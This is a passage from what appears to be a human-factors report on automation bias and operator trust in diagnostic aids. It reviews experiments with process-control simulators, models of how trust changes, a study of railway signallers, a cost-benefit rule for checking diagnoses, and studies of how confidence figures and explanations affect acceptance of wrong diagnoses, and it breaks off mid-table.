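Three of the four students who had checked without attention reported that a nitrogen flow had been normal, although the log showed that they had opened the reading, which was much lower than normal. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings compared. The student who had noticed the contradiction and still approved the diagnosis could not give a clear reason.

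Four of the five students who had checked every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis failed to recall them all, compared with four of the 77 who rejected it. But the students who rejected the diagnosis had just been thinking about the reading that contradicted it, so they would remember that reading better in any case.

The aid's wrong diagnosis predicted a normal flow, and the three students could have come to remember one falsely in more than one way. They may have glanced at the display and seen what they expected. They may also have briefly noticed the low value, accepted the diagnosis, and then inferred from it that the flow had been normal, much as the people Arkes and Harkness studied misremembered symptoms. The students were asked straight after the decision, which left little time for such an inference but doesn't rule it out. In either case, a few seconds after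 opening the reading, they did not recall that it contradicted the diagnosis.

Eleven people are too few to show how common each route is. Incomplete checks accounted for 6 of the 11, but the true share of errors due to them could be anywhere from about 28 to 79 per cent. How often people take each route also seems to vary with the setting. In the first experiment, fewer than half of the errors followed an incomplete check. The novice physicians who judged lung scans often took the third route, but only one of the 11 students did.

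Each route calls for a different remedy. Requiring operators to open both flow readings before approving a repair would help only with incomplete checks. An operator who doesn't take in the readings might benefit from having to write down the two flows. An operator who sees the difference and dismisses it needs a better idea of how often the aid is wrong and how often flow meters are.

### Training with wrong diagnoses

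If seeing an error makes people check more, trainers could deliberately include errors in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this in an experiment published in 2008, using AutoCAMS and an aid that gave some trainees wrong diagnoses. According to Manzey and colleagues, trainees who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept later diagnoses without checking them properly. About 21 per cent of the participants accepted a wrong diagnosis.

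The trainees in the comparison group had only been told that the aid might fail. Operators are often trained this way, through a sentence in a manual or a remark from an instructor, so the extra effect of seeing a failure has practical value.

The same three researchers reported in 2006 that trainees who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the plant more often when the aid gave no alarm. This finding needs confirmation because it came from an exploratory analysis, run without a firm prediction. It raised the question of whether training with missed alarms would instead make trainees look at the plant more often, without making them check diagnoses more thoroughly.

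### Training with missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded for not following the procedure. As before, they warned everyone that the aid could fail, then trained them with it on ten faults. For half of the students, the aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten faults, while for the rest it gave no alarm for two of the faults.

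Trainees can learn from a missed alarm only if they find out about it. The students therefore had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter went through the record with them after each 20-minute unit.

The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly and missed the thirteenth. It detected the fourteenth but misdiagnosed it. A student made an omission error if a missed fault drove a reading past its outermost limit before they switched the system into alarm mode.

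| | Trained with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute shortly before a fault, while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Share of relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

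Students trained with missed alarms monitored the plant more closely when nothing seemed wrong, and far fewer of them let the first undetected fault get out of hand. The percentages are rough because they fit about two people out of 11 and eight out of ten, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The students who had only heard the warning caught up after the aid's first missed alarm, and at the second they did about as well as the students who had trained with misses. In a plant, however, that first miss could leave the tank empty and the pump ruined, so it is better for operators to experience it in a simulator.

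None of this helped the students reject the wrong diagnosis. About three quarters of each group accepted it. By then, every student had worked through at least two faults for which the aid gave no alarm, and those who had trained with misses had worked through four. The second miss in the test came immediately before the wrong diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues also found that students who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other, and they conclude that omission and commission errors are independent. Their sample of 23 people is too small to establish this, because it would reveal a strong link between the two errors but could easily miss a moderate one. The same caution applies to the finding that training with missed alarms had no effect on how students checked diagnoses.

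About 80 per cent of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked it incompletely. On the first nine faults, which the aid diagnosed correctly, they had opened an average of 49 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 89 per cent for the students who later caught the error. An instructor could therefore have used the simulator's log to identify many of the students at risk before the aid gave the wrong diagnosis. The log would not have revealed students who opened all the readings without taking them in. An instructor would have to stop the simulation and ask those students what the readings were.

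### Why the kind of failure matters

Operators need different habits to catch missed alarms and wrong diagnoses. To catch a fault that the aid has missed, they have to look at the plant when no alarm is sounding, often enough to notice a slow change before it goes too far. To catch a wrong diagnosis, they have to hold off acting when an alarm has just sounded and an answer is on the screen. Suppose the tank's gauge once stuck at 60 per cent while the inlet valve was blocked, and the pump ran dry without an alarm. Operators who remember that will probably glance at the flow meters every few minutes on a quiet shift, but they won't necessarily read the meters before they approve a diagnosis of "inlet valve blocked".

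Judging an aid's diagnoses separately from its alarms can be sensible. If the aid misses alarms because someone has set an alarm limit too low, its diagnoses may be unaffected. But if it misses one because a gauge has stuck, and it uses the same gauge to diagnose faults, operators have good reason to doubt its diagnoses too. Trainers could teach operators to ask why the aid failed, so that they know which of its other outputs the failure affects.

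In another process control simulation, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared an aid that gives a wrong diagnosis with one that stops working altogether (*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*). Participants first worked through several trials in which the aid was always right. Then, without warning, it gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

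When the aid was right, participants diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and had a lower workload. Participants who then lost the aid took longer and became somewhat less accurate, while those who received wrong advice lost much more accuracy. Wickens and colleagues had made sure that neither group expected the aid to fail, which earlier comparisons had not done, so surprise alone doesn't explain the difference.

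Switching the aid off is the easiest failure to arrange in a simulator. Practising this way once a year keeps up a crew's skill at finding faults, which it needs to check a diagnosis, but it gives the crew no practice at catching a wrong one. The students in the first AutoCAMS experiment already had the skill to find faults, and many still accepted a wrong diagnosis. They needed practice at using that skill when a diagnosis was already on the screen.

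### What training can be expected to do

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey write that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". In experiments from Manzey's own laboratory, an early failure cut commission errors from nine to two, which is easier to reconcile with that claim if "prevented" means eliminated entirely. Two of the 44 students who had seen an early failure still accepted a wrong diagnosis, even though they had been explicitly warned and had seen the failure within the past two hours. Training can make these errors rarer, but a plant where a single one would be disastrous also needs some other protection.

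Warning people that an aid can fail is clearly not enough to stop them from accepting a wrong diagnosis. In all of the AutoCAMS experiments with a wrong diagnosis described here, the researchers told participants that the aid could fail, and in most of them they also told participants to check. Between a fifth and three quarters of those who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis still accepted its first one. Warnings may do some good, but these experiments can't show whether they do because every group received one.

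Training based on these findings would include at least one wrong diagnosis and at least one fault with no alarm. Bahner and colleagues recommend that trainers cover every function of the aid and how each can fail. Trainers would also have to decide how often to make the aid fail. Missing two alarms out of ten is useful for teaching, but if the real aid misses only one in a thousand, operators may come to expect far more failures than it produces, and then waste time on checks or ignore good advice. The experiment with 88 students suggests that a single error can change how people check.

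How long the effect lasts is unknown. In the experiments with 88 students and with missed alarms, the rehearsed failure and the real test were at most a few hours apart. Operators may go months or years between serious faults, and the routine that students kept up for two hours could lapse long before the next one. Repeating the exercise is the obvious precaution, but the experiments don't show how often to do it.

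General experience in the job helps people catch an aid's errors, but it is not a substitute for seeing the aid fail. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

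These radiologists saw wrong suggestions a dozen times, far more often than the AutoCAMS students did. Yet they performed poorly over the whole set, so a large number of errors does not by itself make people more careful. One reason may be that the radiologists couldn't tell from a mammogram whether they had rated it correctly. In AutoCAMS, a student who approved a wrong diagnosis found out about a minute later, when the repair finished and the alarm stayed red.

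A real plant can be more like the mammogram. Suppose the tank develops a leak of 12 litres a second. The inlet valve can supply only 20 litres a second and the pump removes 10, so the level falls and an alarm sounds. The aid displays "inlet valve blocked", and the operator opens the bypass without checking. The extra inflow brings the level back to 60 per cent and the alarm clears. The operator has made a commission error, but everything on the level display suggests that the aid was right, so they will probably trust it a little more next time. They will learn otherwise only if someone finds the liquid on the ground, or takes the valve apart, and then tells the control room.

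## What operators' trust depends on, and when it is misplaced

People's trust in a machine depends on what they see it do, which can differ from how well it works. Researchers have studied this closely with automatic controllers in a simulated pasteurisation plant. A controller keeps a flow or temperature on target but doesn't diagnose anything, so the results don't apply directly to a diagnostic aid.

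### Faulty pumps in a pasteurisation plant

A pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater, and a three-way valve sorts the heated milk by temperature. In the version of this plant that Jieun Lee (2020) used for the thesis *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat, cooler milk returns to the first vat, and hotter milk goes to waste. Operators set the heating by hand and try to pasteurise as much milk as they can. They can type in the pump rate themselves or leave the pump in automatic mode, which matches the flow of milk entering the plant.

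In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) varied how accurately a pump delivered the requested flow and how accurately it displayed that flow. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment, a faulty pump either delivered 10 per cent more than requested or varied at random around the request, and a faulty display erred in the same two ways. After each run, operators marked their trust in the pump on a line from "none at all" to "extremely high". They also rated related beliefs, such as how predictable the pump was and how well it did its job.

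Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even an error that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. They also monitored it less when they trusted it more.

Jieun Lee's first repeat of the experiment only partly agreed with the original. Twelve students took part, and nine finished without emptying the vat. They trusted the pump less when its display varied at random than when the display was accurate, with average ratings of 75 and 83 out of 100. Errors in the flow itself had no significant overall effect on trust. In eight of the nine versions of the plant, trust correlated more closely with ratings of whether the pump performed the task it was designed for than with ratings of its competence.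 But students who rated the pump highly on one of these qualities usually rated it highly on the other, so the data can't separate the two well.

The experiments also disagree about how trust develops. Muir had expected it to rest at first on predictability, then on dependability (whether operators can count on the machine), and finally on faith that the machine will cope with new situations. The original results showed the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start. Jieun Lee found that dependability was generally the best predictor throughout. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Trust in automation. Part II*, records the published replication as a failure. The experiments had so few participants and used such similar questions that none of these orders is secure. Jieun Lee's experiments do support the simpler findings that trust grows as people use a machine and can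 recover after a fault once the machine works properly again.

### How much trust a fault costs

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, used a similar plant to work out how trust changes from one trial to the next. They fitted an equation to operators' ratings as faults came and went. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray reviewed, give the equation. With its products multiplied out, it is:

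T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T(t) is trust during the current trial, on a scale from 1 to 10, and T(t−1) is trust during the previous trial. Each trial lasted about six minutes. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4 for a pump that departs from its setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent, and zero when the pump works properly. P is the joint performance of the operator and the automation, as a percentage of the best possible.

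The first term makes trust change slowly, because it carries 57 per cent of the last rating over into the next. The term for the pump's fault on the previous trial has a plus sign because that fault has already lowered the previous rating, and part of the drop carries over through the first term. Without this correction, the equation would overstate how long the effect lasts.

If performance stays at 80 per cent and the pump develops a 20 per cent fault (code 2), the equation gives these ratings.

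| Trial | Fault lasts one trial | Fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| First trial with the fault | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Second trial | 8.9 | 7.4 |
| Third trial | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| Many trials later | 9.1 | 7.0 |

The fault immediately lowers trust by 1.5 points, even though performance hasn't changed. Performance would have to fall by about 24 percentage points to lower trust as much in a single trial. This fits Muir and Moray's finding that operators trust a machine less when it makes visible errors that do no harm.

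The equation summarizes averages and leaves out some of what happened in Lee and Moray's experiment. According to Jieun Lee, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered while the fault continued. The equation predicts this partial recovery only if performance improves during the fault, for example because operators learn to work around the pump. Jieun Lee also notes that trust did not return to its earlier level, whereas the equation predicts a full recovery if performance returns to normal.

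In the table, trust regains most of its loss in a single trial, while the AutoCAMS students needed about 20 correct diagnoses before their trust recovered from one early error. One likely reason is that a pump's accuracy is visible continuously, so a six-minute trial provides plenty of evidence that it is working again, whereas a diagnostic aid can be judged only when something breaks. In a plant with one serious fault a month, 20 correct diagnoses would take more than a year and a half.

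### Trust compared with self-confidence

We cannot predict from a trust rating alone whether an operator will use a machine. An operator who rates the tank's level controller at 6 out of 10 has a reason to take over if they rate their own manual control at 8, but will probably leave the controller on if they rate themselves at 4. For this reason, Lee and Moray also asked operators to rate their confidence in their own manual control.

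Their equation from 1994, which Raeth and Reising also report, predicts how much an operator uses automatic control:

A(t) = φ A(t−1) + a [T(t) − S(t)] + b B + random variation

A is the percentage of automatic control, T is trust and S is self-confidence. B is the operator's general leaning for or against automation. The other letters are weights, and φ is how strongly current use depends on past use. Trust and self-confidence affect A only through their difference, so raising both by the same amount does not change A.

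John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the dissertation behind this work, reports that a model of this kind accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. These percentages don't measure the effect of trust alone, because the model also includes the operator's past use and personal leaning, and someone who used automatic control in one trial will often use it in the next out of habit.

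The ratings also don't establish that lower trust makes operators use the automation less. A pump fault lowers trust, but it also gives operators a practical reason to switch to manual control, so trust and use would fall together even if neither affected the other. Operators may also rate the automation lower because they have just decided to switch it off. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that changed people's trust without changing the machine's behaviour.

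In Lee and Moray's (1992) *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, operators were more reluctant to give up manual control than automatic control. They switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic control when disturbances affected only manual control, and some continued by hand until the plant failed catastrophically.

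Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, propose a model that would make operators stay in their current mode. Trust moves part of the way towards the operator's latest estimate of how well the automation is working, and self-confidence does the same for manual control. The operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. Operators switch to manual only when this preference falls below a negative threshold, and return to automatic only when it rises above a positive one.

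The following example, which leaves out the model's random variation, shows how this can keep an operator on manual control for too long. On a scale where 1 is perfect, suppose the operator rates their own manual control at 0.8 and starts with trust of 1 in the controller. A fault cuts the controller's performance to 0.4. With Gao and Lee's setting for inertia, trust moves half of the remaining distance towards that level at each step, so it falls to 0.70, 0.55 and 0.48. At the third step, the preference is −0.33, which is below the threshold of −0.27, and the operator takes over. The fault then clears, and trust climbs back towards 1. But the preference can't rise above 0.2, and switching back requires 0.27, so the operator stays on manual control even though the controller is again the better of the two.

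Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people running a simulated orange juice plant, and it accounted for between 74 and 79 per cent of the variation in the four conditions. They chose some of the model's settings by searching for a good fit, so these figures overstate its accuracy. The threshold seems to matter. When Gao and Lee set it to zero in one condition, the simulated operators kept switching modes, whereas the real operators had usually spent a whole trial in one mode, and the fit fell to 6 per cent.

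For a diagnostic aid, the comparison is between the aid's diagnosis and the operator's own. Some of the novice physicians who judged lung scans compared their own accuracy with the system's aloud. But an operator can also check the aid's diagnosis before accepting it. Trust minus self-confidence may predict which diagnosis the operator accepts when the two conflict, but it is less useful for predicting whether the operator will look at the flow meters and discover a conflict.

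Operators' self-confidence can also become inaccurate. In Gao and Lee's model of the juice plant, operators could always judge the automation but learned how good their manual control was only by using it. Similarly, an operator who accepts every diagnosis at once never finds out what they would have concluded on their own, so their self-confidence rests on old experience or guesswork.

*The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) examines how drivers' moment-to-moment trust relates to their confidence in their ability to monitor the automation, rather than their ability to drive by hand. For diagnostic aids, confidence in monitoring is arguably the more useful kind to measure, because an operator may be sure they could find a fault unaided but unsure whether they would notice a wrong diagnosis.

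### Whether distrust spreads

If an aid fails at one job, operators may trust it less at its other jobs too. Muir and Moray found that when operators distrusted one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another of its functions less. The distrust did not spread to an independent automatic component in the same plant or to other systems. In the tank example, an operator who noticed the inlet valve's controller delivering the wrong flow might also doubt the flow it displays, but would trust the pump as before.

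Bahner and colleagues' training study with AutoCAMS seems to conflict with this. The same software raised the alarms and made the diagnoses, so distrust of one should have spread to the other. Yet students who had seen the aid fail to raise alarms monitored the plant more closely without checking its diagnoses more thoroughly. Earlier training with wrong diagnoses had an equally narrow effect.

The two sets of experiments measured different things, which may explain much of the conflict. Muir and Moray's finding is about ratings of trust, while the AutoCAMS result is about which readings people opened. After a missed alarm, a student might have trusted the aid's diagnoses less but not checked them more, because the extra doubt was too small to justify the effort or because nobody had shown them what a wrong diagnosis looks like. In the experiment with 88 students, trust ratings recovered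 while checking stayed the same.

The functions were also related in different ways. The pump's delivery and its display both concerned the flow. If the two disagree, an operator may not know which is wrong and can reasonably doubt both. A missed alarm is weaker evidence about diagnoses, since a badly set alarm limit need not affect them. If people distrust only the functions they think the cause of an error affects, the two results could both be right.

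Or one of the findings may be wrong. The AutoCAMS study was small enough to miss a moderate effect. In Jieun Lee's first repeat of the pasteurisation experiment, separate ratings of trust in the pump's control and in its display did not differ significantly between conditions. This gives no clear support for spread within a component, but with nine participants it is also weak evidence against it. An experiment that made one function of an aid fail, then recorded both how much operators trusted the other function and how they checked it, would largely settle the matter.

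### Railway signallers and understanding

Students who use an automatic pump for a few hours may judge it differently from people who have worked with the same machine for years. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied 21 British railway signallers who each had at least five years' experience with an automatic route-setting system. The system uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which train goes first when trains run late. It doesn't display which route it will set next. Signallers can intervene by setting a route before the system does, by turning it off for one stretch of track or, rarely, by switching it off altogether.

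Balfe and colleagues observed the signallers for 90 minutes at a time on eight workstations in four signalling centres, recording every five seconds what each was doing. On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of the time only monitoring and 9 per cent intervening. Time spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 per cent, even though traffic at each workstation was almost the same on every visit. Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements about the system, ARS, such as "I understand how ARS works".

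Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who had intervened little, relative to others on the same workstation, with those who had intervened a lot. Those who intervened little agreed more strongly that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more overall. The groups differed on two of the three statements about understanding, but on only one of the six about reliability and competence. The researchers conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability for trust in real safety-critical systems.

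This conclusion goes further than the results. All the signallers rated the same system, so its actual reliability could not explain why some intervened more than others, and the study cannot show that reliability is unimportant. In the pasteurisation experiments, the researchers changed how well the machine worked, so trust could change in response. The signaller study suggests that people with equally reliable automation differ in how well they think they understand it, and that this is associated with how much they leave it alone.

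The study is also small, and its main comparison was between eight signallers and five. It tested 19 statements against three activities, and about three of those 57 comparisons would pass the usual threshold by chance. Nine passed, so chance could explain some of them but probably not all. The study also doesn't show that understanding the system leads signallers to intervene less. Those who let it run may get more opportunity to learn how it behaves, or something else, such as an interest in computers, may explain both. Even a signaller's personal style only roughly predicts how often they intervene, since one signaller intervened at very different rates on the same workstation on two days when it was reportedly running smoothly.

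The study differs from the laboratory results in two other ways. Signallers who monitored more did not report less trust. In the laboratory, Muir and Moray's operators monitored the automation more when they trusted it less, and John Lee found the same with untrusted controllers. Most signallers also considered the system less competent than themselves, and many thought it performed badly when trains were disrupted. If they had simply compared their trust in the system with their confidence in themselves, they would have worked by hand. They nearly always left the system on, probably because it saved them a lot of routine work and let them overrule individual decisions. Operators can likewise reject one diagnosis without switching off a diagnostic aid.

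Balfe and colleagues measured only how well the signallers believed they understood the system, so their actual understanding is unknown. The difference matters for a diagnostic aid because an operator who wrongly believes that the aid uses the flow meters may not check them.

### When less checking is a mistake

Researchers often say that trust is well calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. An operator who thinks the aid is right 98 times in 100 is well calibrated if that is its actual success rate. Whether to check the next diagnosis also depends on what happens when the aid is wrong and how much work the check takes.

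Most definitions of complacency describe a person who monitors an automated system less often than some standard requires, and whose performance suffers as a result (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*). In practice, many researchers have inferred complacency from a missed or late response to a failure. Their reasoning is circular if they then use complacency to explain the same response.

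Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator cannot be judged complacent for missing a signal until someone has worked out how often a good operator would have looked. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as writing that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". If an operator has ten displays to watch and can look at each once a minute, a disturbance that appears on one display for 20 seconds will often go unseen, even if no better schedule exists. An operator is complacent only if they look less often than the best schedule requires, and that can be true even if nothing goes wrong.

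Monitoring an aid also takes attention away from other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Practice may fail because looking away from a reliable machine is sometimes a sensible way to divide one's time.

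Finding the best schedule requires a model of the losses each lapse causes. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides one for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In that model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constantly reliable automation had monitored in a way that led to greater losses. Another model could give a different standard, so anyone who calls an operator complacent should be able to say which losses they have counted.

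### When a check pays for itself

For a single diagnosis, the standard can be a short calculation. Let p be the chance that the aid is wrong, d the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one, L the loss that the operator avoids by catching it, and c the cost of the check. An operator who accepts the diagnosis unchecked loses p × L on average. One who checks pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the check misses the error, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper on average when

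p × d × L > c

Suppose the tank's aid is wrong 2 per cent of the time, so p = 0.02. Acting on a wrong diagnosis loses 1,800 seconds (half an hour) of production, and a check takes the equivalent of 20 seconds. The first two rows of the table use these figures with a good check and a poor one, and the other rows change the aid's accuracy or the size of the loss.

| p | d | L, seconds | Average saving, seconds | Worth a 20-second check? |
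|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 1,800 | 32.4 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 1,800 | 18.0 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 1,800 | 16.2 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 18,000 | 90.0 | Yes |

With the original aid and loss, a check has to reveal at least 56 per cent of errors to save as much time as the 20 seconds it takes. If the likely alternative to a blocked valve is a leak, reading the flow meters would meet this threshold, but reading only the valve command wouldn't. A check also reveals fewer errors when the operator opens the right displays without taking them in. If half of all contradictions go unnoticed, a check that should reveal 90 per cent of errors reveals only 45 per cent, and the average saving drops to 16.2 seconds. Skipping the check would then save time on average, but it would be better to make the contradictions easier to see.

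The rule also applies to each extra reading. Suppose a colleague could walk to the tank's local gauge in two minutes, and the reading would raise d from 0.9 to 0.98. The extra 0.08 is worth less than three seconds on average, so the walk isn't justified as a routine, though it would be if the loss were a fire.

The rule supports Moray and Inagaki's caution when applied to the first AutoCAMS experiment. The aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. If a wrong repair delayed a student by two minutes, even a perfect check would have saved only about six seconds per fault on average, and opening several readings could easily take longer. By this report's definitions, students who skipped readings were complacent, because the researchers had told them to check every diagnosis. Whether they were also overreliant depends on how serious a wrong repair is assumed to be, which is largely up to the experimenter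 in a simulation.

The calculation leaves out several things that matter in a plant. A check can mislead, as when a faulty flow meter causes the operator to reject a correct diagnosis. If this happens in 2 per cent of the cases in which the aid is right, and wastes ten minutes each time, the average saving falls by almost 12 seconds. The good check in the table's first row would then be only just worth making. A check is also more disruptive when other alarms are waiting, and the delay matters more when the fault is getting worse, so c can change from one minute to the next. Regular checking also keeps up an operator's skill and shows them how good the aid is, which may be worth more than the time saved on any one fault.

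Averages are also a poor basis for decisions about disasters. An operator can make up a lost half hour of production over the following year, but saving 20 seconds on thousands of other days doesn't compensate for an explosion. Where a wrong action could injure someone, a site may reasonably require a check that isn't worthwhile by this rule. Also, p is an average over all diagnoses, but the operator needs the probability for the current one. If a contractor has been working on the level gauge all afternoon, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong is much higher than 2 per cent.

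Operators will seldom know p accurately. With a loss of 1,800 seconds and a d of 0.9, a 20-second check takes more time than it saves on average once p falls below about 1.2 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that p is that low, an operator would need to see about 240 correct diagnoses in a row. Somebody would also have to confirm each one by inspecting the equipment, because the operator will remember an undiscovered wrong diagnosis as correct.

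## Showing the evidence, the reasons and the confidence behind a diagnosis

An operator who sees only "inlet valve blocked" has to find the relevant readings, think of other possible faults and guess how likely the aid is to be wrong. Designers can make this easier by showing the readings the diagnosis is based on, the reasoning that leads from those readings to the fault, the aid's confidence, or the rival faults and the evidence against them.

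Suppose the tank is leaking 2 litres a second and the aid wrongly displays "inlet valve blocked", because its rule uses only the valve command and the level. The table shows what each addition might look like.

| Addition | What the tank display might show | Step of the check it should help |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Valve command 60%, level steady at 60% | Finding the aid's evidence and making sure it is current and comes from working sensors |
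| Reasoning | At 60% the valve should overfill the tank. The level is steady, so the valve must be passing too little | Testing whether the conclusion follows, and what else would have to be true |
| Confidence | 90% | Deciding whether to check, and how much effort to spend |
| Rival faults | A leak would also raise the valve command, but inflow would exceed outflow | Thinking of an alternative and choosing a reading that discriminates |

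The listed readings are accurate, but they fit a leak equally well, so the list helps mainly if the operator notices that the flow meters aren't on it. The reasoning is easier to fault because it includes a claim that the operator can check against the inlet meter. That meter reads 12 litres a second, exactly what a healthy valve passes at 60 per cent. The confidence figure may prompt a check but doesn't help the operator decide where to look. The list of rival diagnoses directs the operator to the flow meters, provided that whoever built the aid thought of leaks.

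Researchers have judged displays of evidence, reasons and confidence by whether people like them, trust the aid more, decide faster or make better decisions. These outcomes often don't improve together. Operators can also reject more wrong diagnoses without getting better at checking, since an operator who rejects every diagnosis will reject every wrong one. A display helps with checking only if it widens the gap between how often people accept right diagnoses and how often they accept wrong ones.

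### Confidence figures

*Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (Salvador and Sundstrom, 1994) describes an experiment in which people learned to diagnose faults in a communications network. A computer then proposed diagnoses, each with a stated probability of being right. Participants could examine information about the network before accepting or rejecting each diagnosis. When the stated probability was higher, they examined fewer pieces of information and accepted the diagnosis more often, including when it was wrong.

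Operators can sensibly check less when the aid is more confident, provided its confidence figures are accurate. In the earlier calculation for the tank, a good 20-second check saves time on average if the aid has more than about a 1.2 per cent chance of being wrong, so an operator could skip the check at a stated confidence of 99 per cent. But if diagnoses marked "99%" are right only 95 per cent of the time, skipping the check would be a mistake, because it takes 20 seconds but saves 81 on average.

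An aid can also give a wrong diagnosis with high confidence when its rules don't include the real fault. If it divides 100 per cent among the three faults in its rules, it may assign 95 per cent to one of them when the real problem is a stuck gauge, which isn't among the three. The 95 per cent applies only if one of those three faults is the cause, so it is much less reassuring than a 95 per cent probability that the diagnosis is right.

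*The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) found that clinicians accepted a computer's diagnoses only somewhat more often when the stated confidence was high. Seven clinicians considered fictional patients with balance disorders and accepted or rejected the computer's diagnosis of each. The researchers had written the diagnoses themselves, made half of them wrong, and given each a certainty either below 30 per cent or above 75 per cent. The clinicians accepted 21 of the 26 diagnoses with high certainty and 18 of the 26 with low certainty.

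The clinicians were right to give the figures little weight, because the high-certainty diagnoses were wrong as often as the low-certainty ones. But they had no way of knowing this, and some may not have understood the percentages. Four made comments that showed they were confused about what "certainty" meant. Several wanted to know how the suggested diagnosis compared with the alternatives, which is reasonable, since a diagnosis with a probability of 28 per cent may be a poor guess or may be far more likely than any alternative.

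A numerical likelihood may help more when it comes with reasons. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) asked people to diagnose simulated spacecraft faults with an AI agent. In one session, the agent described the likelihood of its diagnoses in words, and in another it gave numerical likelihoods with detailed justifications. Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the version with numbers and justifications was particularly effective at improving their performance in those cases. Because the numbers and justifications appeared together, the experiment can't show which helped.

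### Fuller explanations and overreliance

The clinicians in Bussone and colleagues' study also saw different amounts of evidence. Four saw the patient's history, symptoms and examination results listed beside the diagnosis, and the other three saw only the examination results. These counts come from the 52 decisions they made.

| | Fuller list | Shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 12 of 13 (92%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
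| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 11 of 15 (73%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| All decisions that were correct | 16 of 28 (57%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Clinicians whose trust rose | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

Bussone and colleagues conclude that the fuller list encouraged overreliance and that the shorter one led clinicians to rely on their own limited knowledge. On these figures, the fuller list made clinicians more willing to accept any diagnosis, right or wrong. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong diagnoses was 19 percentage points with the fuller list and 17 with the shorter one, so the fuller list hardly helped clinicians distinguish the two.

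But with only seven people, individual habits could explain all of this. One clinician who saw the shorter list accepted all eight diagnoses, and so made four of that group's seven wrong acceptances. The researchers ran no significance tests and describe the study as exploratory.

The clinicians' comments are more informative than the counts. One took the fuller list as proof that the system was matching the patient against medical knowledge, and spoke of an algorithm that knew the latest research. There was no algorithm, and the list contained only facts that the clinicians had typed in themselves, placed beside a diagnosis that the researchers had written in advance. Another clinician saw this more clearly and complained that "it just tells me what I know already". A tank display that repeats the valve command beside "inlet valve blocked" could give operators the same false impression that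 the evidence has been weighed.

A much larger experiment found a similar pattern. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, once with an AI system's prediction and once without. The system was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation from a language model.

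| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
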